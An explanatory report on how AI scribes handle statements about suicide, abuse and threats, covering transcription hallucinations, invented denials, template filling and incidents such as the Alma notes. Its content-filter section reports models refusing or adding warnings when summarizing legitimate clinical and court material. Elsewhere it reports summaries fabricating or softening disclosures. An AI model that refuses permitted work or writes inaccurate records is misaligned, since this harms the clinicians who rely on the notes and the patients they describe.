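# How AI summarizers should handle statements about self-harm, abuse and threats

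## How a summary comes to contain a risk statement nobody made

An AI scribe is a program that listens to a consultation or visit and drafts the official note. It is one kind of summarizer, a system that turns a conversation or record into a shorter written account, usually with a language model (software that has learned from a very large body of text to produce plausible text). Doctors, therapists and social workers use scribes mainly to cut paperwork. Psychiatrists now use them routinely, according to *AI scribe functions in psychiatric practice* (Roth and Ayers, 2026). *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) cites an estimate that about a third of social workers use generative AI tools that can transcribe. Britain's Ministry of Justice has piloted a scribe with probation officers.

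A risk statement is a sentence in a note saying that someone may harm themselves or others, or has suffered or committed abuse. It can lead to a hospital admission or a child protection inquiry, and if it is missing, nobody may follow up. AI scribes sometimes add risk statements that no speaker made or leave out ones that a speaker did make.

Most scribes work through the same steps. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a scribe that eight psychiatrists in Dubai tried with people trained to play patients. A microphone recorded the conversation, speech recognition turned the sound into words, and a language model drafted a note to fit a template that the psychiatrist had chosen beforehand. Many tools also label who is speaking. The professional then reads the draft, corrects it and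 signs it. It is often hard to tell which step caused an error because, as Roth and Ayers point out, a product may write the whole note in one pass or assemble it from several models, and the clinician who signs it cannot see which.

### An example, and five ways to get it wrong

In a hypothetical appointment, a doctor asks a patient how she has been. She answers, "Some mornings I don't see the point of getting up. My brother tried to kill himself last year." The doctor says he is sorry to hear it and moves on, and he never asks about suicide.

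A faithful summary would be: "Patient says that some mornings she does not see the point of getting up. Her brother attempted suicide last year. Clinician did not ask about suicidal thoughts." Without the last sentence, a later reader could not tell whether the clinician had asked. Each faulty version below contains one error. "Suicidal ideation" is the clinical term for thoughts of suicide.

| Error | Definition | Faulty summary |
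|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A statement that nothing in the source supports | "Patient reports a plan to end her life." |
| Omission | Something important in the source that the summary leaves out | "Patient reports low energy in the mornings." |
| False denial | A claim that a person denied a risk when nobody asked, or when they did not deny it | "Patient denies suicidal ideation." |
| Wrong speaker | One person's words, acts or history given to someone else | "Patient attempted suicide last year." |
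| Wrong time | A past event written as current, or the reverse | "Patient's brother is currently suicidal." |

The plan is clearly fabricated. "Patient reports suicidal thoughts" would be a less clear-cut case. It is false as a report, because she reported no such thoughts, but a careful clinician who heard those two sentences might well suspect she had them. Much of the disagreement about what a scribe should write concerns the difference between what a person said and what a listener might reasonably infer.

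A false denial is worse than an omission in one respect, because it gives the next clinician reason to think a colleague has already asked about suicide, whereas an omission leaves that clinician as likely to ask as before. The wrong-speaker error is hard to catch because the transcript does mention a suicide attempt last year, so a check that only searches for matching words will find a match.

### From sound to words

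*Beyond human ears*, a 2025 review of the risks of AI scribes, notes that these tools cannot capture body language or visible distress. If a patient looks at the floor and shrugs when the doctor asks about suicide, the audio recording has only a gap after the question.

Gaps in speech can lead to invented text during transcription. Speech recognition models typically write a transcript piece by piece, and each piece depends on both the audio and the words already written. Where the audio contains no speech, the model can still continue from the earlier words and produce fluent text. The best-studied case is Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recognition model. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language impairment. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts that about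 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences found nowhere in the audio, and that 38% of those inventions were harmful, for instance because they introduced violence. Harmful inventions therefore appeared in roughly four clips in a thousand. Inventions were more common for speakers with longer pauses, and long pauses are ordinary in therapy.

Most of the text Whisper invents is more mundane than this. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which one version produced text for 40.3% of inputs that contained no speech, often a repeated acknowledgment or a phrase typical of subtitles. A pause in a session is therefore much more likely to be transcribed as a stray "thank you" than as a mention of an overdose. Whisper has built-in checks against such failures, but *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced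 by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that it still invents text and sometimes repeats its own output in a loop. Newer systems have the same problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) found that three other recognisers produced text for 25% to 29% of files containing only noise, while a model trained to register uncertainty in the signal did so for 4.5%.

Speech recognition can also drop words. All six products in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a 2025 comparison for primary care, omitted words or other content at least once. The evaluators thought the errors in the transcripts did not affect the overall content, which is plausible for most of a medical visit. But a single missing word can turn a denial into a threat, as when "I would never hurt him" is transcribed as "I would hurt him."

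An interpreter can lose a patient's disclosure before any software processes it. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, a 2026 study of simulated visits, planted 20 interpreter errors and found 11 of them in one scribe's notes and 12 in another's. Of the 10 errors in interpreting what the patient said, one scribe carried over 8 and the other carried over all 10.

Then the software has to work out who said what. It compares pitch, tone and pace, as Plinth's *The Complete Guide to AI Transcription for Charities and Social Workers* explains, and it does worse with background noise, similar voices or people talking over each other. A family visit can have all three. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians in California who correct such drafts. Some had seen a spouse's organ transplant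 recorded in the patient's history. Other drafts included a different patient's chemotherapy, because a nurse had come into the room to discuss it. Better voice separation would not protect the patient in the invented appointment, because she spoke about her brother herself. Even if the software labels every speaker correctly, the next step can still drop the words "my brother".

### From words to a draft

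The language model receives the transcript with instructions to write a note. Professionals want clinical terms and no small talk, so the model has to reword the transcript, not just shorten it. This rewording is useful, but a lot of meaning changes at this step.

A summary can record a denial that the patient never made. One of the Dubai psychiatrists had asked a patient about hearing voices, and the draft said that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist was pleased with this translation into clinical language. Bokhari and colleagues were more wary, because the same phrase could appear when the clinician had asked something different or had not asked at all. Roth and Ayers explain that "patient denies suicidal ideation" implies a direct question and a direct no, while "does not endorse" leaves open whether anyone asked, and a psychiatrist may choose the second wording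 on purpose. Models probably produce "denies" easily because it is so common in medical notes.

A summarizer can also misinterpret an idiom it has recorded accurately. For example, a father says he will kill his son if the boy fails maths again, and the draft summary reads "Father threatened to kill son". *Beyond human ears* lists misread context among the failures that clinicians have met in practice, but it names wrong treatments and care plans as the consequences, so the concern about idioms is based more on reasoning than on recorded cases.

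In one recorded case, a language model lost a real risk by reading a note too literally. Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026), in *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, compared 63 psychiatric notes with versions that a language model had rewritten for patients. One note recorded that a patient's urge to punish herself had gone and that she was no longer taking paracetamol, which she had been using to harm herself. In the rewritten version, she had simply stopped taking paracetamol, as if it were a prescribed medicine. Another note said "No suicidality", which the model changed to a statement about suicidal thoughts alone, omitting intent and behaviour. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is long out of date, and it was rewriting notes instead of listening to people, so the study shows the kinds of error that can occur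 but gives little evidence of how often current scribes make them.

Summaries can also change how certain a statement was or what time it referred to. A clinician in Guo and colleagues' interviews complained that when they said "possibly this", the draft recorded a definite finding. Others found old diagnoses, mentioned in passing, listed among the patient's current problems. When a patient corrected their story, drafts could also keep the earlier version unless somebody restated the correction. If a patient mentions suicidal thoughts early in a session and explains twenty minutes later that she had them in her teens, a draft with this fault would report them as current.

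A short note has to leave out most of the conversation. In CELCIS's 2026 webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Oliver Bruff of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, described records that covered the weather or somebody's pets when the social worker needed them to cover parents' intense arguments and a child's distress. He had also heard of a record that mentioned suicidal ideation although nobody had discussed it.

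### The template

Scribes often fit the draft to a fixed set of headings. In children's social care, Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025) describes tools that turn recordings into forms and plans. A psychiatric template may well have a heading for suicide risk, and nothing in the invented appointment belongs under it. The model can leave the space blank, write "not discussed", or write the usual entry, "denies suicidal ideation".

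Some evidence suggests that AI summarizers invent content to fill empty headings. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a 2026 hospital trial, 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported made-up material, including drug allergies, smoking status, blood pressure and living arrangements that nobody had talked about. These are standard items on a medical form, so the template may have led the model to add them. But a model that has learned from ordinary notes might add the same items without any headings.

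Errors are especially likely in the mental status examination, the section of a psychiatric note where the clinician describes how the patient looked, moved, spoke and thought. A surgeon may say "abdomen soft" aloud during an examination, but psychiatrists rarely narrate what they see. Roth and Ayers explain that the scribe therefore has to infer it from the conversation. One of the Dubai psychiatrists found a patient's mood recorded as "euphoric" when it was not. Roth and Ayers also describe how one such guess can affect the rest of the note. A severely depressed patient moves very slowly but answers coherently, and the draft records normal movement, then proposes a plan suited to a milder depression. Because the two sections agree, the clinician has less reason to doubt either.

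The template in Dubai, by contrast, marked undiscussed topics as "not done". The psychiatrists liked this, and one noticed from it that the forensic history was missing. Roth and Ayers expect scribes to leave suicide out of the note when nobody mentions it. So a heading for suicide risk doesn't have to produce a false denial. That seems most likely when the template has no accepted way to record that nobody asked. Running one conversation through a template with such an option and one without would be an easy way to test this.

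### Content filters

Companies that offer language models often put safety filters around them. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service screens both input and output by default for categories including sexual content, violence and self-harm. If the content exceeds a set severity, the service blocks the request and returns an error. An AI scribe's input may be a patient's account of abuse.

In *Azure OpenAI*, a post on a Microsoft forum, Müller (2025) reported that the content filter kept blocking routine psychiatric phrases such as "no self-injury intentions", even after his company had relaxed the settings as far as it could. A forum moderator, listed as Microsoft external staff, replied that the system often cannot tell a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent. A month later, Elhanafy (2025) described medical notes left incomplete for the same reason in *Handling Content Filters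 for generating SOAP Notes for a Medical Use Case*. *Why is my sensitive content blocked?* (Henehan), from the vendor of the clinical writing tool BastionGPT, warns users that the topics of child abuse and sexual misconduct can still trigger a block.

Models can refuse without any separate filter. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) had five open models summarize passages from Swiss court rulings, most of them about sexual offences and minors. GPT-OSS refused 14.7% of the time and Llama 7.2%. The other three never refused, but two of them added warnings to 8% and 10.5% of their summaries. Only Qwen did neither, so the problem depends heavily on the choice of model. Refusals were far more common in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), where models declined on average 44% of requests to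 label themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence, most often because the accounts were too graphic.

Clinicians can tell when a note is blocked, because they get an error or nothing, but softened wording is harder to spot. BastionGPT advises its users to write "disclosed abuse" or "alleged assault", since graphic or colloquial wording is far more likely to cause a refusal. This is sensible advice for getting a report finished, but it replaces a child's own description with a category. It is difficult to establish how often models tone accounts down unprompted. Wuhrmann and colleagues tried to score this but gave up, because the language models they used as judges could not do so consistently.

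### Sign-off, and who reads the note

In the last step, a person reviews the note. Roth and Ayers write that under current malpractice rules, the physician who signs a note is fully responsible for it. Review practices vary widely. Some of the social workers Bruff interviewed skimmed for two minutes, while others checked line by line. Some errors are also harder to catch than others. Anyone who was in the room should notice an invented suicide plan. A missing sentence is easier to overlook because nothing on the page points to it, and so is an invented "denies suicidal ideation" because the phrase is so common in notes.

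People who were not in the room then act on the text. Other clinicians plan treatment from it. A neurosurgeon told Guo and colleagues that a note must show certain criteria before the insurer will approve an operation. Joung, Nam and colleagues point out in *Making Visible, Making Invisible* that social work notes affect who gets welfare support. Courts use care records in decisions about families. Police officers sit in some of the same meetings as social workers and children, and some British forces have banned AI transcription in those meetings because they doubt its accuracy. The person described may also read the note. American patients have had a legal right to prompt access since 2021, and adults who were in care as children ask for their files.

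## How often summarizers invent, alter or miss risk statements

Therapists, social workers and patients have reported individual errors of this kind, including invented accounts of abuse and suicidal thoughts. Researchers and auditors have counted errors in AI-drafted notes, but they have not counted errors in risk statements separately from errors in drug doses, allergies and other content. So there is good evidence that scribes sometimes invent risk statements and often lose mental health information, but very little evidence of how often they omit a real disclosure or add a false one.

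### Reported cases

The most serious reports concern Alma, an American platform that handles insurance paperwork and record-keeping for therapists. In early December 2024 its note-writing tool, Note Assist, began putting false statements into notes. ClearHealthCosts, a health news site, obtained a transcript of the complaints on Alma's internal forum. One therapist wrote that a note falsely recorded past child sexual abuse and a medical condition. Another complained that a note portrayed a client as a child abuser. A third said the tool was adding substance abuse and suicidal issues to the notes of clients who had neither.

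Alma's staff replied that Upheal, the Czech company that makes the technology, attributed the errors to "hallucination", meaning text that a model produces without support in its input. The two companies later said in a joint statement that one section had contained inaccuracies in roughly 1% of all notes since Note Assist began, and that they had fixed the problem in under two business days.

The 1% figure counts notes with any inaccuracy in that section, so the share with invented abuse or suicidal thoughts was presumably much smaller. But it is a percentage of all notes since the launch months earlier, and the fault seems to have lasted only days. If Note Assist had produced notes at a steady pace for six months, 1% would be about two days' output, so the fault could have introduced errors into most of the notes written while it lasted. An error that starts suddenly and stops after a repair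 also looks more like the result of a faulty software change than like a language model's ordinary errors. The companies' figure is therefore a poor guide to how often Note Assist made things up in a normal week.

Alma and Upheal delete the underlying data once a therapist finalizes a note, so nobody outside the companies could check the notes against the sessions. But the therapists knew what their clients had told them, several complained, and the companies accepted that the notes were wrong. This shows that a commercial scribe has invented abuse and suicidality in notes about real clients.

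There is less evidence from British social work. The Ada Lovelace Institute consulted 39 social workers in 17 local authorities, all with experience of AI transcription tools, for a study published in February 2026. One of them described a draft that indicated suicidal ideation when the client had "at no point" talked about it, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. The worker noticed the error before the text went into the case note.

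This is a first-hand account of one draft, but retellings can make it look like several. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, writes of "false reports of suicidal ideation" in the plural, and the record that her colleague Oliver Bruff mentioned at the CELCIS webinar is probably the same one. A rate can't be calculated from the interviews, because the 39 interviewees may have produced thousands of drafts and nobody counted them. The interviewees also varied widely in how carefully they checked drafts, so some were much more likely than others to find an invented sentence. Some errors did get past them, and one worker had seen wrong names and a conversation about somebody's cat in children's files.

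In a third case, the false statement reached another doctor. Rebecca Green, an Australian, had surgery for kidney stones in March 2026 and later read the letter her urologist had sent to her family doctor. It described her as microdosing psychedelic mushrooms and suggested that this could explain earlier bleeding around the kidney. She had never taken them, and she worried that the claim would affect her compensation for a workplace injury. Gefen (2026) reports in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, drawing on reporting by Australia's ABC, that the urologist apologized and corrected the letter. She said the claim seemed to come from an error in dictation or transcription but could not establish how it got there, so the AI scribe is a likely but unproven source.

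Drug use is not a risk statement as defined here, but in this case, unlike the other two, the false detail had become part of a medical explanation, which made it more believable to the next reader. False entries can also prompt action without anyone reasoning about them. Fortune (2025) reported that a London patient was invited to diabetic eye screening because an AI-generated record wrongly listed diabetes. NHS officials called the incident a one-off human error.

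All of these cases are fabrications, but that probably has more to do with which errors people notice than with which errors scribes make most often. A missing disclosure is harder to spot than an invented one, and the client may never see the note. The lack of news stories about missing disclosures is therefore very weak evidence that scribes rarely miss them.

### The Ontario tests

Simulated consultations avoid this problem because the evaluators know what each recording contains. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, gave the same two recordings of simulated consultations to every company bidding for a place on its list of approved scribes. Medical professionals then judged whether the scribes' notes were accurate and complete.

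All 20 of the scribes that won approval had made at least one kind of error:

- Nine fabricated information. Some notes recorded anxiety that nobody had discussed, or steps such as a referral for therapy.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six of them did so in both.

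These figures count products, so they look worse than a count of notes would. For mental health omissions, six products failed on both notes and eleven failed on one, so 23 of the 40 notes (58%) were deficient. Between 9 and 18 of the 40 notes contained fabrications, depending on how many products invented something in both of their notes.

Even 58% is a very high rate, but it rests on only two conversations. If one recording contained a remark that was easy to overlook, most of the products would have missed it, and the 40 notes would amount to far fewer than 40 independent tests. The auditors do not specify the missing details, which might have included suicidal thoughts or only how long the patient had been sleeping badly. They also give no figure for details unrelated to mental health, so the results cannot show that scribes do worse on mental health than on the rest of a consultation.

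Some notes included the fabricated finding "no masses found" although nobody in the recording had discussed masses. This is the same kind of error as writing that a patient denied suicidal thoughts when nobody had raised the subject.

Supply Ontario's tests probably made the products look better than they are. The companies generated their notes offline and submitted them afterwards. They signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but the auditors point out that a company could have processed the recordings several times or altered the output. The approval process also did little to exclude inaccurate scribes, because accuracy counted for 4% of the total score and a company could score zero on it and still be approved.

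The Ontario figures may not describe scribes on sale now. Supply Ontario tested the systems before its list took effect in April 2025, more than a year before the audit came out in May 2026, and language models have improved a great deal since. The age of the tests is much weaker evidence that the problem has gone away. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote in June and August 2026, though medication, allergies and invented examinations featured heavily among the failures. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, had also found scribes making these errors. Neither finding shows whether current products would still miss the mental health details in Ontario's two recordings.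 Running the same recordings through current versions would be an inexpensive way to find out.

### Error rates for notes in general

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) at Tortus AI, a company that makes a scribe, made a much finer count in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4 write a note for each of 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations under 18 different set-ups, which gave 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript for fabrications, and every sentence of the transcript against the note for omissions. A senior clinician settled their disagreements.

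Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) had no support in the transcript. The doctors classed 84 of these as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) were clinically relevant but missing from the notes, and 286 of these omissions were major.

A rate of 1.47% sounds reassuring partly because it is measured per sentence. The notes averaged 29 sentences, with about one major fabrication for every five notes and almost two major omissions for every three notes.

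The averages also combine set-ups with very different error rates. In one, the model broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from those. This produced 54 hallucinated sentences in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the study's total. Of the two best set-ups, one produced one major fabrication and ten major omissions in 25 notes, and the other produced two major fabrications and no major omissions in 25 notes. All the set-ups used the same model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, so a buyer can't infer much about a scribe's error rate from its model alone.

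This study's closest category to false denials is what the researchers call negations, sentences that contradict what somebody said in the consultation. Negations made up 30% of the hallucinations, and the researchers considered them the most worrying type. But most appeared in the plan section, where they would be more likely to misstate a treatment instruction than to invent a patient's denial. And if nobody had asked about suicide, a summary saying the patient denied suicidal thoughts would contradict nothing in the transcript, so it would presumably count as an ordinary fabrication.

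In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), Taylor, Jost and colleagues studied an AI scribe in real clinics. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used it to produce 7,545 notes, and they rated 356 of the drafts it wrote for them. They reported omissions in 18% of these drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and details from the visit that were misattributed or included by accident in 9.3%. A draft could fall into more than one category. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they thought an error could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

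Some of the errors involved information fairly close to a risk statement. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Another wrongly stated that the patient was on methadone, an opioid prescribed for both addiction and pain. A third left out a discussion about safety at home and a recommendation of assisted living. On a scale from 0 to 5, the physicians rated the potential harm of the first error 2 and of the other two 3. A patient whose record wrongly suggested heroin addiction might have rated the methadone error higher.

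Doctors who rate notes from their own visits know things a transcript leaves out, but these physicians judged the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit. A physician who has forgotten a remark cannot report that the scribe missed it, so the true omission rate may well be above 18%. The physicians were also volunteers who adopted the tool early, most rated fewer notes than the researchers had requested, and none was a psychiatrist.

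| Source | Material | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor General of Ontario | 20 products, two simulated recordings, before April 2025 | 9 of 20 products | 17 of 20 products (mental health details) |
| Asgari and colleagues | 450 GPT-4 notes on 25 mock consultations | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 notes from real clinics, 2024 | 11.5% of notes | 18% of notes |

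The percentages in these rows are not comparable. Similar differences between studies probably explain much of the spread in published hallucination rates for medical summaries, which range from 1.47% to 61.6% according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. In all three sources, omissions outnumber fabrications, although the reported cases give the opposite impression. This is partly because a summary has to leave things out, and doctors can disagree about what it should have kept.

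Notes written by people also contain mistakes. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions per clinician-written note, which is worse than the results from their own best set-ups. But UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes an evaluation in which AI scribes' notes were consistently worse than clinicians' notes, especially in thoroughness. These results could both be true if a carefully tuned set-up can beat a busy clinician but typical products do not. Neither comparison measured risk statements separately, so AI scribes may still miss fewer disclosures than tired professionals do.

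### The Whisper figures

The 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, which found invented phrases in about 1% of Whisper transcripts, is still the best known in this area. It is also the only one discussed so far that counts invented violence as part of a defined category. It is now mostly of historical interest, but people quote it alongside other studies that seem to contradict it.

Fortune (2024) reported that a University of Michigan researcher had found hallucinations in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings. Koenecke and colleagues found them in 1% of separate clips, but much of the gap could come from length, since a public meeting can go on for hours. If each clip has an independent 1% chance of containing a hallucination, a recording as long as 160 clips has an 80% chance of containing at least one. A therapy session is also much longer than a clip, so a small rate per clip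 could mean a considerable rate per session.

Parker wrote in late 2025 that newer foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks) had made speech recognition far more accurate, although she gave no measurement. Newer recognizers can still invent text from noise alone. A scribe also passes its transcript to a language model, which might drop an implausible sentence or blend it into the note. The 2024 figures show that transcription alone can add invented violence to a record, but they can't be used to estimate how often a current scribe does so.

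### From general rates to risk statements

None of these studies reports how often scribes invent, alter or miss risk statements. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarization, only one of which had analysed risks to patient safety. Frederic Reamer, a social work professor who has written a book on AI in behavioural health, told ClearHealthCosts in 2025 that he had found almost no reputable studies of whether these tools document sessions accurately.

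A general error rate can't be assumed to apply to risk statements, because each type of error needs its own denominator. For fabricated risk statements, the denominator is the conversations in which no such risk came up, which is nearly all of them. For omissions, it is the conversations that contained a real disclosure. Their share of all conversations, called the base rate, is low in most medical settings. For false denials, the denominator is the conversations in which nobody asked, or in which the person did not say no.

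A general study like the one of 356 notes from California can establish little about any of these. Even if the physicians had looked specifically for invented suicidal thoughts and found none, the true rate could reasonably be as high as about one note in 120, by a standard statistical rule (3 divided by 356). At that rate, more than 60 of the 7,545 notes from the two-month pilot would have included invented suicidal thoughts.

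The evidence on omissions is even weaker. If, for illustration, 2% of the patients had disclosed suicidal thoughts, the sample would have contained about seven disclosures. A scribe that recorded all seven could still miss a third of disclosures in the long run, so even a perfect result in a study of this size would not show that a scribe is safe for clinics to use.

A survey like this one might miss false denials altogether. The physicians had to say whether a draft contained "inaccurate, undiscussed" information that the AI had made up. A draft might say that a patient denies suicidal ideation when nobody asked. If the patient is not suicidal, the statement is undiscussed but hardly looks inaccurate, and many physicians would let it pass. The same statement about a suicidal patient would be dangerous, but a physician who never asked cannot tell the two cases apart.

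It is also unclear whether to expect more or fewer errors in risk statements than in the rest of a note. A patient's plan to end her life may be the most important thing in an appointment, so a model instructed to keep what is important should seldom drop it. An indirect remark like "I don't see the point of getting up" is less obviously important and easier to omit. The rate of fabrication probably depends heavily on the setting. Therapy notes often contain histories of abuse and suicidal thoughts. If models fill gaps with whatever is typical of the kind of note they are writing, as the invented allergies in the hospital trial suggest, they would be most likely to invent such histories and thoughts in therapy notes. The Alma reports fit this explanation but do not confirm it. If it is right, data from primary care, where most of the measurements come from, would tend to understate the problem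 for therapists.

Altered statements are the hardest to count because the summary still mentions the subject. The best evidence that models change how severe a problem appears comes from social care. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma model downplayed women's physical and mental issues compared with men's when it generated and summarized case notes. If the same tendency extends to abuse and self-harm, a summary could make a woman's disclosure sound milder than a man's, and an evaluator who checked only whether the summary mentioned the disclosure would miss the change.

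## The case for recording any possible risk, and what each error costs

A scribe that writes risk statements more readily will catch more real disclosures but also invent more. Better error rates alone would not determine how it should handle a doubtful remark, because somebody still has to decide how many false statements are worth accepting to avoid one miss. One view is that a scribe should flag any possible risk for the reader, because people can sort out the false flags afterwards.

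### Why a miss can be worse than a false alarm

Britain's National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health studies suicides by people who had been in contact with mental health services in the previous year. *Annual Report 2026* (Appleby, Kapur and colleagues, 2026) records 18,602 such deaths in the UK and Jersey between 2013 and 2023. In 46% of cases the last contact came within a week of the death, and in 81% the clinicians had judged the immediate risk at that contact to be low or absent. If a patient hints at a plan during a last contact and the note leaves the hint out, others may never get the chance to act on it.

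People also often hide suicidal thoughts. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021) describes psychologist Joseph Obegi's review of 22 studies. About half of people with suicidal thoughts denied them when a health professional or researcher asked, and about half of those who died by suicide had denied them in the week or month before their death. In one study, nearly 60% of the people who reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them by telephone less than 24 hours later. A patient who reveals such thoughts once may not do so again, which makes the one remark more valuable.

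The same evidence shows that flagging can achieve only so much, because a scribe can't record a disclosure that nobody made. *Eight ‘truths’ about suicide* says that many of these deaths come without warning and that people often hide their intent. In *Suicidal Communication Prior to Suicide in Children and Young Adults*, a Swedish study of medical records, about 90% of the young people had seen a health service in their last two years, but only about 30% had any suicidal communication in their records. Some of the others may have said something that nobody wrote down, but a perfect scribe would probably have had nothing to record for a large share of them.

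Missed abuse may continue, because a child whom a doctor sends home undiagnosed may go back to the person who caused the injury. Berger and Lindberg, in *Early Recognition of Physical Abuse*, cite a 1999 study in which doctors had missed an earlier chance to diagnose 32% of cases of abusive head trauma, a form of child abuse that can kill. The figure is old, and child abuse paediatrics has become a specialty since then, but it shows why people in child protection worry so much about the first missed sign.

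The target of a threat may not know that the conversation took place. In 1969 a student told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman. Nobody warned her, and he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows or should know that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Many other American states have since adopted some version of this duty. A therapist who takes over a case can hardly meet that duty if the previous therapist's note left out the threat.

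Reporting duties also support recording possible risk, because they often begin well before certainty. Where the law requires professionals to report child abuse, a suspicion is enough, as *Recognizing and Responding to Child Maltreatment* explains. Guidance in England is similar. *Child maltreatment* (2009), from NICE, which writes the health service's clinical guidelines, defines "suspect" as a serious level of concern that falls short of proof, and tells professionals who suspect maltreatment to refer the child to social care. Referral is standard practice when a child discloses maltreatment, even if some details are imprecise. A scribe that recorded only what was certain would leave out things that professionals have a duty to act on.

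OpenAI has stated the general view most plainly, though about chatbots rather than scribes. Its *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes alerts to parents whose teenagers may be thinking about harming themselves. The company expected some false alarms but thought it "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) goes further and screens everyone for suicide risk. According to HMP Global Learning Network (2026), 88% of veterans who had received VA care in the past year completed a screening, and 96% of those identified as at risk had a follow-up evaluation and a support plan within 24 hours.

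### What a false flag can lead to

A false flag does almost no harm if the professional deletes it from the draft. The social worker who found invented suicidal ideation in a draft deleted it, but told the researchers that it "could have had implications further on down the road", as Professional Social Work Magazine reports. The implications would depend on who read the note next.

A doctor who reads that a patient has a plan to end her life, and who can't reach her, may ask the police to check on her. A child protection team that reads "Father threatened to kill son" may visit the home and interview the boy. Both responses are reasonable if the statement is true, so a false statement can send officials to someone's home without anyone making a further mistake.

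The statement can also contribute to a detention. In England, doctors and other approved professionals can have someone detained in hospital for assessment for up to 28 days. They have to examine the person first, so one false line is unlikely to be enough, but it could tip a borderline decision. The benefits of detention are uncertain even for people who are ill. *Suicidality and Hostility following Involuntary Hospital Treatment* notes that earlier observational studies found only limited improvement in general symptoms and little or no social gain, although defenders answer that detention is mainly meant to reduce danger. *Suicide after involuntary psychiatric care*, a Swedish study, found that most earlier research reports a higher risk of suicide after involuntary care, while a few studies report a lower risk or no association. Hospitals detain people who are already in great danger,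 so this doesn't show that detention causes suicides, but it does make an unnecessary detention hard to treat as a harmless precaution.

CASCAIDr, a British organisation that advises people on their rights to adult social care, warns in a commentary on the Ada Lovelace Institute's study that distorted AI-written records can also affect court decisions and people's ability to challenge what is written about them. Life and disability insurers often ask about medical history, so an invented suicide attempt could lead to a higher premium or a refusal of cover. Such harms are difficult to trace. For example, a parent who loses time with a child after a judge has read a long file can rarely show that one sentence changed the decision.

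When a summarizer wrongly flags a threat, the record names a suspect as well as a possible victim. Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026) quotes James Arrowsmith, a partner at that law firm, on an intelligence report that West Midlands Police prepared before a football match. The report contained an AI hallucination, which he said undermined the entire decision-making process. The case shows that an invented detail can get into an official assessment of danger. It doesn't show how often AI scribes invent threats, because the police report was not a summary of a consultation.

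Flags also affect what people disclose later. Families who fear a report may stop attending sessions or share less, according to *Recognizing and Responding to Child Maltreatment*. Obegi lists fear of hospitalization, shame and stigma among the reasons patients hide suicidal thoughts. False flags can therefore lead to later misses, so flagging is not a simple trade of false alarms for lives saved.

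The burden probably falls unevenly. Clinicians are disproportionately likely to test for abuse, or to report it, when a family is poor or African American, according to NEJM Journal Watch. It describes a study in which 32 child abuse paediatricians submitted summaries of 730 consultations for colleagues to review. The doctors who had met the family were more likely to skip testing than those who had only the summary. Meeting a family may wrongly reassure doctors, in which case a written flag would help correct this. Or a summary may leave out details that explain an injury innocently. Either way, people who know a family only from a document may act differently from someone who has met them.

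#### Copies and corrections

Electronic records make it easy to paste an old entry into a new note. After this happens a few times, a false history of self-harm can appear in several documents by different clinicians, and the copies look like independent confirmation. Correcting the first document does not correct the others.

Rebecca Green got the mention of mushrooms removed from her urologist's letter because the urologist agreed that it was wrong. A patient whose doctor disagrees has weaker options. American law lets patients request an amendment, but the provider can refuse if it considers the record accurate, and the patient can then add a statement of disagreement. British data protection law gives people the right to have inaccurate facts corrected, but a professional's opinion is harder to remove. If the company deletes its recordings, as Alma and Upheal do, nobody can go back and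 check what the patient said.

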